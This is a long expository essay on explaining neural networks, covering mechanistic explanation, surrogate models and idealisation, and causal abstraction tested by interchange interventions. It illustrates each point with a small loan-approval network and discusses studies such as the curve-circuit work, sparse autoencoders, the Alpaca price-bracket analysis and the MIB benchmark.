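The two-of-three rule does better if we read it as two steps, counting the favourable answers and then comparing the count with two. The hidden unit computes this count, x1 + x2 + x3, before it subtracts 1. The rule is a sketch because it leaves out the subtraction and the cut-off at zero, but what it does contain corresponds to something real in the network.

The same rule fails the mapping test for the network with a hidden unit for each pair. That network matches the list of three sufficient pairs to which all twelve loan trees reduce. Each of its hidden units reaches 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1, and the last step approves if any unit reaches 1. The rule and the list both have perfect fidelity to both networks, so a surrogate fitted to outputs alone could pass the mapping test only by luck.

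A decision tree can pass the mechanistic test. In the exact trees of Monke and colleagues, each split tests whether a particular unit is on, so each split corresponds to a state of the network. But naming real parts meets only half of the test. Narendra and colleagues built causal models from the filters of three image networks. Every variable stands for a real filter, but for two of the networks the equations reproduced the network's behaviour poorly.

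Craver also suggests how to tell real parts from fictional ones, which matters most in a large network. A real part should have a stable set of properties and be detectable by several independent methods, and researchers should be able to use it to change other things. It should also exist under the conditions the explanation covers and be relevant to the phenomenon. To test relevance, researchers can disable the part and observe the whole, or activate the whole and observe the part. A supposed part that appears under only one analysis method, or only for bizarre inputs, is suspect.

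### Whether a network is a mechanism at all

The mapping test assumes there is a mechanism to map onto. There may not be one if, as Buijsman holds, a network is a mathematical object that many kinds of computer can run. Rabiza notes that computers usually simulate networks by multiplying arrays of numbers, and only rare specialised chips give each unit its own physical node. A strict mechanist, who wants every relevant part specified, could therefore object that a network is an abstract computation that leaves out the machinery.

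Rabiza's reply draws on the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who with Craver argued in 2011 that a functional description is a mechanism sketch, which omits the physical details but still restricts what they can be. For example, any hardware that runs the loan network needs a state with three distinguishable values, because h can be 0, 1 or 2. A device that distinguished only two values might make all the same decisions, but it would carry out a different computation.

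Piccinini also describes functional mechanisms, whose organised parts have the function of producing some capacity, and he allows these to be purely mathematical. His example is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a device that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Its parts and their organisation explain what it computes even if nobody builds one. Rabiza argues that the same holds for neural networks.

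The first part of this reply is a concession that the description of a network is incomplete. Whether this matters depends on what is being explained. The type of chip is irrelevant to why the loan network refuses the applicant (1,0,0), but it might be essential to explaining why a faulty computer approved (0,0,0). Rabiza makes a similar exception for cases where the hardware affects performance, such as a large language model running on a smartphone.

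The appeal to mathematical mechanisms is less convincing, because the activities Machamer and colleagues describe produce changes over time, and a formula by itself changes nothing. It seems safer to say that the mechanism is the network running on a computer, described in terms of units rather than transistors.

### Too many tiny parts

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel raised a more practical doubt. Understanding a program often means knowing its components and how they relate, but she thinks a map of them would not be enough when they are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as a network's neurons are.

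Rabiza replies that researchers can look for better parts than single neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. They used 8 billion data points to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a combination of features. It produced more than 4,000 features, each responding to something specific, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human evaluator, who was not told which were features and which were neurons, found the features much easier to interpret.

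This answers only part of Creel's doubt, because there are about eight times as many features as neurons. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, deal better with the large number of parts by pointing out that a pattern can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, so researchers may need to work it out only once. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree and think researchers can find out how far a given network can be decomposed only by trying. Rabiza accepts that some operations of individual neurons may remain obscure, and that knowing a network's components doesn't guarantee knowing the overall rules it follows.

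### Isolated outputs and the whole system

Kästner and Crook argue mainly against relying on what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers choose a separate explanation tool for each question and audience. They accept that such tools are useful. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But they argue that answers about isolated outputs, even taken together, do not explain a network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. Without such an explanation, it is hard to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations.

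Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this mistake, and that highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the model's insides found neurons that respond to both images and text. Knowing this makes it easy to explain the mistake and to predict what CLIP will do with other labels.

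The loan example also supports the argument, because a set of correct local rules for all eight applicants would be the same for both networks. Kästner and Crook also distinguish a global explanation, which covers a whole model in some respect, from a holistic one, which captures its entire functional structure. The five-split tree is global but not holistic.

The CLIP example does not quite show that safety requires holistic explanations, since finding one kind of neuron was sufficient to explain the mistake. Kästner and Crook say that relatively abstract descriptions may be enough for some purposes. They also acknowledge that this research takes far more time, money and skill than applying a ready-made tool, and that it may be worth doing only when the stakes are high.

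### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Kästner and Crook, like Rabiza, base much of their case on one study, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which investigated how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article from the same project, explains that curves make a good test because they are only a modest step beyond the simple edges that networks are widely agreed to detect in their first layer, and because artificial curves are easy to generate.

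For each neuron, the researchers synthesised an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families that respond to features such as edges, lines and curves. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve neurons to the input. Edge detectors feed rudimentary line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

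A rival hypothesis was that the neurons responded to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general. The researchers tested this with artificial images and found that the responses did not depend on a shape's colour or on whether it was filled in.

Finally, the team recomposed the circuit. One of them set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the algorithm they had described. They then showed artificial curves to both networks and compared how strongly the curve neurons responded. The handmade neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

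On its own, the match in responses shows only fidelity, because a differently organised circuit might also have achieved it. The handmade circuit is stronger evidence than a surrogate's fidelity score because the researchers took the circuit's organisation from InceptionV1's own weights. Reading the weights gave evidence that the parts were there, and rebuilding the circuit showed that those parts, organised as described, were enough to produce roughly the right responses. The explanation covers only curve detection, not how the classifier goes on to recognise a dog or a car.

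The list of parts was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The study sampled images across ten levels of activation for each feature, because the strongest examples alone can be misleading about what a feature responds to.

### Explanations already inside the network

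Research of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the search for explanations of neural networks that are:

- model-level, so that they concern the network itself and not a larger product built around it;
- ontic, so that they refer to things that really exist and not to convenient fictions;
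- causal-mechanistic, so that they trace the process from input to output without gaps;
- falsifiable, so that evidence could show them to be wrong.

The five-split tree is model-level and falsifiable. As an account of the loan network's workings, it fails the other two conditions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that networks contain explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, and its internal computations use them. They call the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of these regularities its ur-explanation. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

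Saying that a network contains an explanation is odd, since a hidden unit that adds three numbers doesn't make anything clearer until somebody describes it. The phrase makes more sense on Salmon's view that explanations are structures in the world rather than descriptions of them. The substantial claim is that a researcher's description can be right or wrong about definite facts in the network, and this is true of the loan network.

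The proposed measure of faithfulness is harder to apply. As the count of favourable answers in the two-of-three rule goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, h takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 2. So h doesn't match the count, although the sum inside the hidden unit does. Somebody has to decide which internal values to compare with which steps of the explanation, a problem that work on causal abstraction addresses directly.

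Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and say mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The curve study supports this conjecture for one circuit. They think the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose, because a safety guarantee may require much more than a rough attempt to steer a model.

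### How much detail to include

Mechanists have long disagreed about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver places models on a scale from sketches to ideally complete descriptions, which include everything relevant to every aspect of a phenomenon. He considers Hodgkin and Huxley's model deficient because it omits the molecular machinery that opens and closes the ion channels. Levy and Bechtel argue that when a system's behaviour depends on how its parts are connected, a good explanation can leave out what the parts are made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more common view among mechanists is that explanations need significant detail, but several critics think omitting detail can improve an explanation or at least do it no harm.

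The two sides are closer than this suggests. Craver says that an ideally complete description would be useless to people because they could not keep track of it, and he accepts that higher-level explanations can ignore many details. He wants more *relevant* detail. Which details are relevant depends on the question, but he regards their relevance to a given question as an objective fact.

The loan network's cut-off at zero is a good example. Without it, h would be −1 instead of 0 for the applicant with no favourable answers and unchanged for everyone else. All eight decisions would stay the same. An explanation of the decisions can therefore omit the cut-off, but an explanation of the internal computation would be incomplete without it. Craver could accept this, and so could Levy and Bechtel.

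Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that some models in computational neuroscience create difficulties for the mapping test itself. These models seem to explain by identifying a calculation that neurons perform, while leaving out the biological details that a mechanistic explanation is supposed to include. If that is right, a surrogate might explain a network by identifying its calculation, with very little detail about how the network carries it out.

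This would help defend the two-of-three rule, which leaves out some of what the first loan network does, but not the five-split tree, which adds an order of questions that the network doesn't follow. Abstraction can justify leaving out true details, but defending the tree would require arguing, as proponents of idealisation do, that an explanation may contain falsehoods.

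## Whether an approximate model can explain: truth and idealisation

The argument against explaining a network with a partly false model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation must be true.
2. A surrogate that is simpler than its target model is false of it somewhere.
3. Therefore, the surrogate does not explain the target model.

Philosophers call the first premise factivity. Páez (2019) gives the usual reason for it in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. If false accounts could explain, we would have to accept that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy explained the motions of the planets. Knoks and Raleigh report in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* that the philosopher Juan Durán compares typical surrogates to Ptolemy's model. Astronomers used that model to predict the positions of planets for centuries, so good predictions are not enough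 to make a model explanatory.

To test the argument, we can cut the five-split loan tree back so that it refuses everyone without a high income. The three remaining splits are on income, then debt, then job, and the tree approves applicants with a high income who also have low debt or a stable job. It is wrong about only one of the eight types of applicant, (0,1,1), so its fidelity is 87.5 per cent.

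### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends the second premise. She writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a surrogate that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal it, making the original unnecessary.

Rudin's argument treats fidelity and faithfulness as the same thing. The two-of-three rule has perfect fidelity to the network with three hidden units, although it is a simpler procedure. Rudin could reply that the bank should replace the network with the rule, but that would come too late for people the bank had already refused. Her premise is more plausible for large networks, where a readable surrogate usually gets some outputs wrong and nobody can check them all.

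Rudin also considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. She infers that a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and that people therefore cannot trust either the explanations or the black box.

The first step is, if anything, too favourable to surrogates. Each of the eight types of applicant has three answers that could change, which gives 24 questions about whether a single change would reverse the decision. The three-split tree gets six of these wrong, or 25 per cent, which is twice its error rate for decisions. For example, it correctly approves the applicant (1,1,1) but wrongly implies that she needed her high income.

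The second step is weaker, because a poor explanation of a network is not evidence that the network is unreliable. Knoks and Raleigh discuss work on medical AI by Durán and Jongsma, who would base trust on other evidence, such as software checks, tests under varied conditions and the system's track record.

Rudin's best example is COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. A linear model fitted to scores that vary nonlinearly with age will have errors, and a race term can reduce them if race and age are correlated.

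If Rudin is right, changing a defendant's race while keeping age and criminal history fixed would change the linear model's output but not COMPAS's score. The surrogate would then be wrong about the question ProPublica wanted to answer. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She would rather replace COMPAS altogether, and points to a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts reoffending equally well.

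### Models with a limited range

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models that work only within limits. Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering, but satellite navigation also has to account for general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know where those laws are accurate enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people given a surrogate need to know the same about it, or it may mislead them.

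They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A model's positive analogies are the properties it shares with its target, its negative analogies are those it doesn't share, and its neutral analogies are those nobody has checked. The three-split tree's decisions about applicants with a high income are positive analogies. Its decision about (0,1,1) and the order of its splits are negative analogies. For a large network, the surrogate's outputs on most possible inputs are neutral analogies, because nobody has compared them with the network's.

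Stating the range of inputs a surrogate applies to can make a false surrogate true. The claim "Among applicants with a high income, the network approves those with low debt or a stable job" has no exceptions. It leaves out the part of the tree that contains the error, but this omission doesn't make it false. The second premise therefore fails for surrogates whose range is stated accurately.

The range also affects what a surrogate seems to show. Suppose we fit a linear surrogate to the approval of (1,1,1), using only single changes to her answers. None of these changes reverses the decision, so income gets a weight of 0. If we fit the surrogate to all eight types of applicant instead, income gets a weight of 1/2, because the network approves three quarters of those with a high income and one quarter of the rest. Mittelstadt and colleagues show that popular tools differ in this way, and say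 that no choice of range is better in advance. Both weights are correct for their range, but an applicant who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Falsehoods that make no difference

Some scientific models contain falsehoods even within their range. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. If this explanation is good, the first premise of the argument is too strict.

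The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that such falsehoods do no harm because an idealisation omits or distorts only factors that make no difference to whether the phenomenon occurs (summarised in Páez 2024, *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*). Those factors may affect how a particular event came about, but they don't explain why it did. Everything the model presents as making a difference must still be true, so Strevens keeps a restricted form of factivity.

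Two refused applicants show how this works for the three-split tree. The network refused applicant (1,0,0) because she had neither low debt nor a stable job, either of which would have been enough for approval. The tree gets this right, and its error about people without a high income doesn't affect her case. The network refused applicant (0,0,1) because he had neither a high income nor low debt, either of which would have been enough. In his case the same error is serious, because the tree wrongly implies that low debt would not have helped him.

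Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to answer the objection that explainability tools merely rationalise a network's decisions. He argues that LIME works much like an idealised scientific model, and that a surrogate can provide adequate understanding without perfect fidelity or an algorithm similar to the network's. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, lists some benefits of idealisation: an idealised model can be simpler, leave out unimportant information and highlight particular causal patterns.

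On Fleisher's account, as Knoks and Raleigh set it out, a person understands why something is so if she grasps an explanation made up of information about the relevant causal patterns. Grasping it means accepting it and being able to use those patterns. By this standard, the tree is enough for applicant (1,0,0), who can use it to work out that paying off her debts would get her approved. It gives applicant (0,0,1) only part of the pattern, because he would learn that a higher income would help but not that lower debt would.

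Another approach is to weigh a surrogate's errors against its size. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a proposal by the researcher Anders Søgaard to minimise a weighted sum of the two. For the loan trees, this could be

cost = w × (share of decisions that are wrong) + (number of splits),

where w is how much we care about errors.

| Tree | Share wrong | Splits | Cost |
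|---|---|---|---|
| income only | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25w + 1 |
| three splits | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125w + 3 |
| five splits | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The income-only tree is best if w is below 16, and the five-split tree if w is above 16. Schuster and Boge think the right balance depends on context, since someone debugging a model needs more faithful information than a user deciding whether to trust a prediction.

The formula counts errors regardless of what they are about. Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) illustrates why this matters with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. RIVM later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. *SIDEs* points out that containing falsehoods cannot by itself be what was wrong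 with the model, since the ideal gas law contains them too.

The contrast suggests asking whether a distortion affects the conclusion people want to draw. People used the nitrogen model to divide responsibility between sources, and the simplification changed that division. The three-split tree has the same fault for applicants without a high income, because it attributes their refusal entirely to income. A different tree with one error might have made that error elsewhere and received the same penalty in the formula.

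This test is hard to apply to a large network. Knoks and Raleigh observe that scientists who simplify a physical process choose what to leave out, so they have a reasonable idea of when those omissions might matter. Researchers who fit a surrogate don't know how the network turns inputs into outputs, so they may not know what the surrogate leaves out.

### From explanation to understanding

In his 2019 paper, Páez accepts that surrogates are false and that explanations must be true, but argues that the field should instead aim for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map, for example, distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but helps passengers understand the network as long as its lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who says a good model need only be "true enough" for its purpose.

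Páez names three conditions for a suitable surrogate. It must fit the black box accurately and reliably enough, come with enough information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended users. Mittelstadt and colleagues emphasise the second condition. They see the resemblance between surrogates and scientific models as a reason to look for other kinds of explanation, whereas Páez sees it as a point in favour of surrogates.

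Understanding still requires some truth, however. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man plainly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez contrasts him with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The engineer's theory is also false, but correcting it for relativity would not change the engineer's conclusion about which part failed, whereas the homeowner is wrong about the cause itself. Strevens's distinction explains why the two cases differ while still requiring an explanation to be true about what made the difference.

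In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes replacing the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He measures people's understanding of a system by what they can do, such as fix it, game it, or correctly predict what would happen if something changed. Researchers can test these abilities but often don't. He cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies.

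This standard restores much of the truth requirement that Páez wanted to relax, because it requires predictions about changes to be true. He replies that many what-if claims are impossible to verify. That may be so in climate science, but anyone who can run a network can check claims about its inputs directly. If an applicant uses the three-split tree with confidence but wrongly concludes that low debt would not help him, he has misunderstood the network, even if he finds the tree clear.

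*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the practical dilemma as a choice between "model-faithful rationales that no one can use" and appealing stories only weakly connected to what the model did. An explanation can sometimes avoid both problems. In the loan example, the two-of-three rule is readable and correct about every decision.

### Models of models

Páez's 2024 paper compares simple surrogates with toy models, the very simple and highly idealised models that scientists use to understand complicated phenomena. Páez says a toy surrogate must approximate the target model's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. He doesn't give a figure for how close the approximation must be because he thinks that depends on who will use the surrogate and for what. A rough tree might be enough for an applicant planning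 her next step, but an auditor would need to know about (0,1,1).

In science, a toy model and a full model represent the same phenomenon in the world, whereas a surrogate represents another model. It can therefore be correct about that model and still be a poor guide to the world, as the tree extracted from the diabetes model was.

Páez also argues that surrogates don't fit either of the usual kinds of idealisation. Galilean idealisations make a problem tractable, and scientists expect to remove them as their methods improve. Removing every simplification from a surrogate, Páez says, would turn it into the model it was meant to explain. That is true of simplifications about the computation, but adding two splits to the three-split tree removes its only error about decisions without turning it into the network.

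Aristotelian idealisations, which include Strevens's, keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez thinks surrogates can't be of this kind, because one network can have many equally accurate surrogates, while a factor either makes a difference or doesn't. He says there is no known ground truth to choose between the surrogates. But the twelve five-split loan trees agree about every change of input that would alter a decision, and differ only in the order of their splits. On Strevens's account, this order is irrelevant to explaining the decisions. Where two surrogates disagree about an input, running the network on that input shows which is right about it.

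### Surrogates as interpretations of an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) keep the word "explanation" and the requirement that explanations be true. They argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Páez describes how they apply this argument to several philosophical accounts of explanation, including the older view that an explanation derives an event from laws and particular facts. In a neural network, the weights and architecture serve as the laws, and the input supplies the facts.

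The derivation for the applicant (1,1,0) is short. Her inputs give h = max(0, 1 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, which reaches the threshold, so the network approves her. A network with a million weights would also have a derivation for each decision, but it would be far too long to follow.

On their view, a surrogate interprets an existing explanation by giving one that is easier to understand. The surrogate therefore need not contain the whole truth, since the full derivation does. This also suggests checking an interpretation by asking which parts of it follow from the full account. The two-of-three rule follows, because h is at least 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1. The five-split tree's decisions also follow, but the order of its splits does not. The three-split tree's decision for (0,1,1) contradicts the full account.

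Páez objects that a list of weights isn't a law, since it describes one artefact and laws must be general. Schuster and Boge are also sceptical that a network instantiates a law. They may be right, but the derivation for (1,1,0) is valid whether or not its premises are laws.

Páez's other main objection is that nobody can verify the values in the hidden layers, because many different settings of a network's weights could predict equally well. This is an obstacle for an outsider who sees only outputs, but much less of one for a developer, who can read the weights from the file. In 2019, Páez also argued that networks are partly random, but most of the randomness he describes comes from training and testing, and in his later chapter he accepts that a trained model does not behave randomly. The more serious weakness in the proposal is that a person who can't follow the full derivation can't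 check most surrogates against it either.

### Explaining decisions and explaining operations

Knoks and Raleigh ask for a principled way to tell a useful simplification from an oversimplification. Strevens's idea of making a difference provides much of what they ask for, but whether a simplification is useful depends on whether the surrogate is meant to explain the network's outputs or its operations.

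If the question is about the network's outputs, a falsehood is harmless if correcting it would not change any answer about the effects of changing the inputs, within the stated range. If the question is about the network's operations, correcting the falsehood must also not change the account of the network's internal steps, at the level of detail the question requires. The table applies both tests to the loan network with one hidden unit.

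| Surrogate | What is false or missing | As an account of decisions | As an account of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-split tree | wrong about (0,1,1); asks questions in order | correct only if limited to high incomes | wrong |
| five-split tree | asks questions in order | correct | wrong |
| two-of-three rule, read as counting and comparing | omits the subtraction and the cut-off | correct | correct but incomplete |

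The same five-split tree can therefore be a good explanation of why the network refused somebody but only a how-possibly model of the network's operations. The bank could find the three-split tree's mistake with a single test application from someone with low debt, a stable job and no high income, but it couldn't use test applications, however many it ran, to show that the five-split tree applies its splits in an order the network doesn't follow.

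## Simpler causal models matched to a network's internal states

Test applications change only a network's inputs. To test the steps between input and decision, a researcher must also change the network's intermediate values and check whether the resulting decision matches the surrogate's prediction. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published a general account of abstraction between causal models in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2021. This approach treats the network as a detailed structural causal model and the surrogate as a simpler one. The surrogate abstracts the network if interventions on the two correspond.

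### Matching one intervention with another

The comparison needs an alignment map, τ, which says which internal states of the network count as which values of the surrogate's variables. Let N be the network, A the surrogate and i an intervention on the network. Then A abstracts N if

τ(N after i) = A after τ(i)

for every intervention i under consideration, where τ(i) is the matching intervention on the surrogate. We can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the surrogate, and we should end up in the same place. This gives researchers a way to test by experiment the mapping that Kaplan and Craver demand of explanatory models.

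Whether a simpler model matches a network can depend on which internal state is chosen. The loan network's hidden value h cannot be mapped to the count of favourable answers, because h is 0 whether the count is 0 or 1. A test of whether the network counts should therefore intervene on the sum inside the hidden unit before the cut-off, which is always one less than the count.

Most tests use interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records an internal state. Then the researcher runs it on another input, called the base, but overwrites that state with the recorded value. For the hidden unit h, base b and source s, we can write the resulting output as

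N[h ← h(s)](b).

The same operation on a variable Z of the surrogate gives A[Z ← Z(s)](b). This kind of intervention only gives the state values that some actual input produces, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports as the main argument for it. Setting h to 0.5 is also an intervention, but no applicant produces that value, so it is unclear what a surrogate should predict in that case.

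Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these experiments in which the two outputs agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, give a formula that allows several sources at once. With one source it becomes

accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ τ(N[h ← h(s)](b)) = A[Z ← Z(s)](b) ],

where the sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in a set D and 1[…] works as in the formula for fidelity. If the accuracy reaches 100 per cent, Wu and colleagues think a researcher may claim to have found a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only correct one.

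### Two surrogates with the same eight decisions

Two surrogates for the loan network show what this test adds to fidelity. Model A has one variable, Z, which is 1 if at least two of the three conditions hold, and it approves the loan if Z is 1. The alignment map sets Z to 1 if the hidden unit's value, h, is at least 1, and to 0 otherwise.

Model B has a variable P, which is 1 if the applicant has both a high income and low debt. It approves if P is 1, or if the applicant has a stable job and either a high income or low debt. Both surrogates make the same decision as the network in all eight cases.

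Eight possible bases and eight possible sources give 64 interchange interventions. The network's decision depends only on h, so after the swap the network always gives the source's decision. Model A's decision depends only on Z, so Model A does the same and passes all 64.

Suppose we align P with h. After a swap, Model B approves if the source's P is 1 or if the base meets the second condition. The three bases that meet it are (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1).

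| Source | Network after the swap | Source's P | Model B after the swap | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) | refuses every base | 0 | approves three bases, refuses five | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | approves every base | 0 | approves three bases, refuses five | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | approves every base | 1 | approves every base | 2 × 8 = 16 |

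Model B passes 42 of the 64, or 66 per cent. It fails, for example, on the base (1,0,0) with the source (1,0,1). The source has h = 1, and a run on the base with h set to 1 ends in approval. But the source's P is 0 and the base has no stable job, so Model B's output is refusal.

Model B would also fail with any other way of reading P from h. Applicants (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) both have h = 1, but P is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so no function of h can give the correct P for both.

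A score of 66 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because a variable that does nothing would score 50 per cent. Swapping its value would never change the surrogate's decision for the base, and that decision matches the source's in 32 of the 64 pairs. The score also depends on which pairs are tested. If the sources were all applicants with a high income and low debt, Model B would pass all 16 experiments. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the settings that matter most.

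Model B is a good account of the other loan network, which has a hidden unit for each pair of inputs. If we align P with the unit for income and debt, Model B passes all 64 interventions. That unit is 1 exactly when P is 1, and the other two units become 1 under Model B's second condition. This test distinguishes the two networks, which no test on outputs could do.

Model A passes on both networks, provided that we read Z from all three hidden units together in the second one. The test is easy to pass because Z is little more than the decision itself. If we replace everything the last step uses with the source's values, the network outputs the source's decision. Model A's perfect score therefore shows where the network holds its decision but very little about how the network computes it. Model B is more specific about the intermediate steps and can be wrong about them.

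### How Alpaca checks a price

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many units. Suppose one unit holds h + g and another holds h − g, where g is an unrelated quantity. Swapping either unit alone would change g as well as h, but half the sum of the two units is h, so a researcher could swap that combination and leave g unchanged.

Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. Let n(b) and n(s) be the activity of a layer for the base and the source, written as lists of numbers. The method multiplies each by a matrix R, which rotates the coordinates, takes some coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

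new activity = R⁻¹( K·R·n(b) + C·R·n(s) ).

Here C keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to 0, and K does the reverse. A training procedure adjusts R to maximize interchange-intervention accuracy.

Wu and colleagues extended the method so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This was the first time that anyone had applied causal abstraction to a general-purpose model of that size, according to their review of earlier work. They gave Alpaca two prices and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell between the prices. It was right 85 per cent of the time. They then compared four possible algorithms:

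- Left boundary: a yes/no variable records whether the amount is above the lower price, and the last step checks the upper one.
- Left and right boundary: two yes/no variables record the two comparisons, and the answer is "yes" if both hold.
- Midpoint distance: the algorithm finds the midpoint of the two prices and checks whether the amount is within half the width of the bracket.
- Bracket identity: one variable stores the whole bracket and passes it to the last step.

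All four solve the task perfectly, so only a test of the network's internal states could distinguish them. The table compares the best accuracy at any layer and text position with the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

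The two boundary models are clearly better, and they are compatible with each other, since the second only adds a variable for the upper price. The scores can exceed Alpaca's 85 per cent accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached by itself. The boundary variables appeared most clearly around layer 10 of 32, shortly after the model had read the amount, and the model later copied them to the position from which it answers. Unlike the variables in a fitted tree, the surrogate's variables therefore have a place and an order in the network.

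A search that trains millions of numbers to raise a score may succeed by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore tried it on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. Some alignments still reached 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer. But those alignments fell to 0 per cent in every robustness check, whereas Alpaca's scores stayed high. An alignment learned with the prices 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94, and scored 0.95 when the researchers changed the prices to 2.51 and 5.51. Alignments scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the question and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False".

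The result is good evidence that Alpaca forms something like the two comparisons and uses them. It doesn't show how Alpaca compares two prices, because the surrogate simply assigns the variable its value. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the two-variable model's best accuracy was 0.71. That model always gives the right answer, so it can't fully explain wrong ones, and Wu and colleagues say that future work should model the errors as well.

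### Finding a position but not a carried one

The Alpaca study tested one task on one model. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) covers several tasks and models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

One of its tasks is adding two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm is the one taught at school, with a variable for the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the base carries a 1 and the source doesn't, so replacing the base's value of the variable with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Another task is answering multiple-choice questions, where the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

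The table gives the best accuracy at any layer of Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent. The questions are from a set of easy school science questions.

| What the test swaps | Position of the answer | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|
| directions found by distributed alignment search | 84 | 65 |
| a selection of neurons | 82 | 58 |
| a selection of sparse autoencoder features | 67 | 55 |
| the layer's whole activity at one position in the text | 72 | 45 |

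Mueller and colleagues find strong evidence for the position variable but only weak evidence for the carried 1. On the smaller Gemma-2 model, results for the carried 1 were no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that rotations can't isolate.

In these tests, sparse autoencoder features matched the variables of a causal model no better than ordinary neurons did, even though people find the features easier to interpret. Rabiza had cited features of this kind in reply to Creel's worry that a network's parts are too small and numerous.

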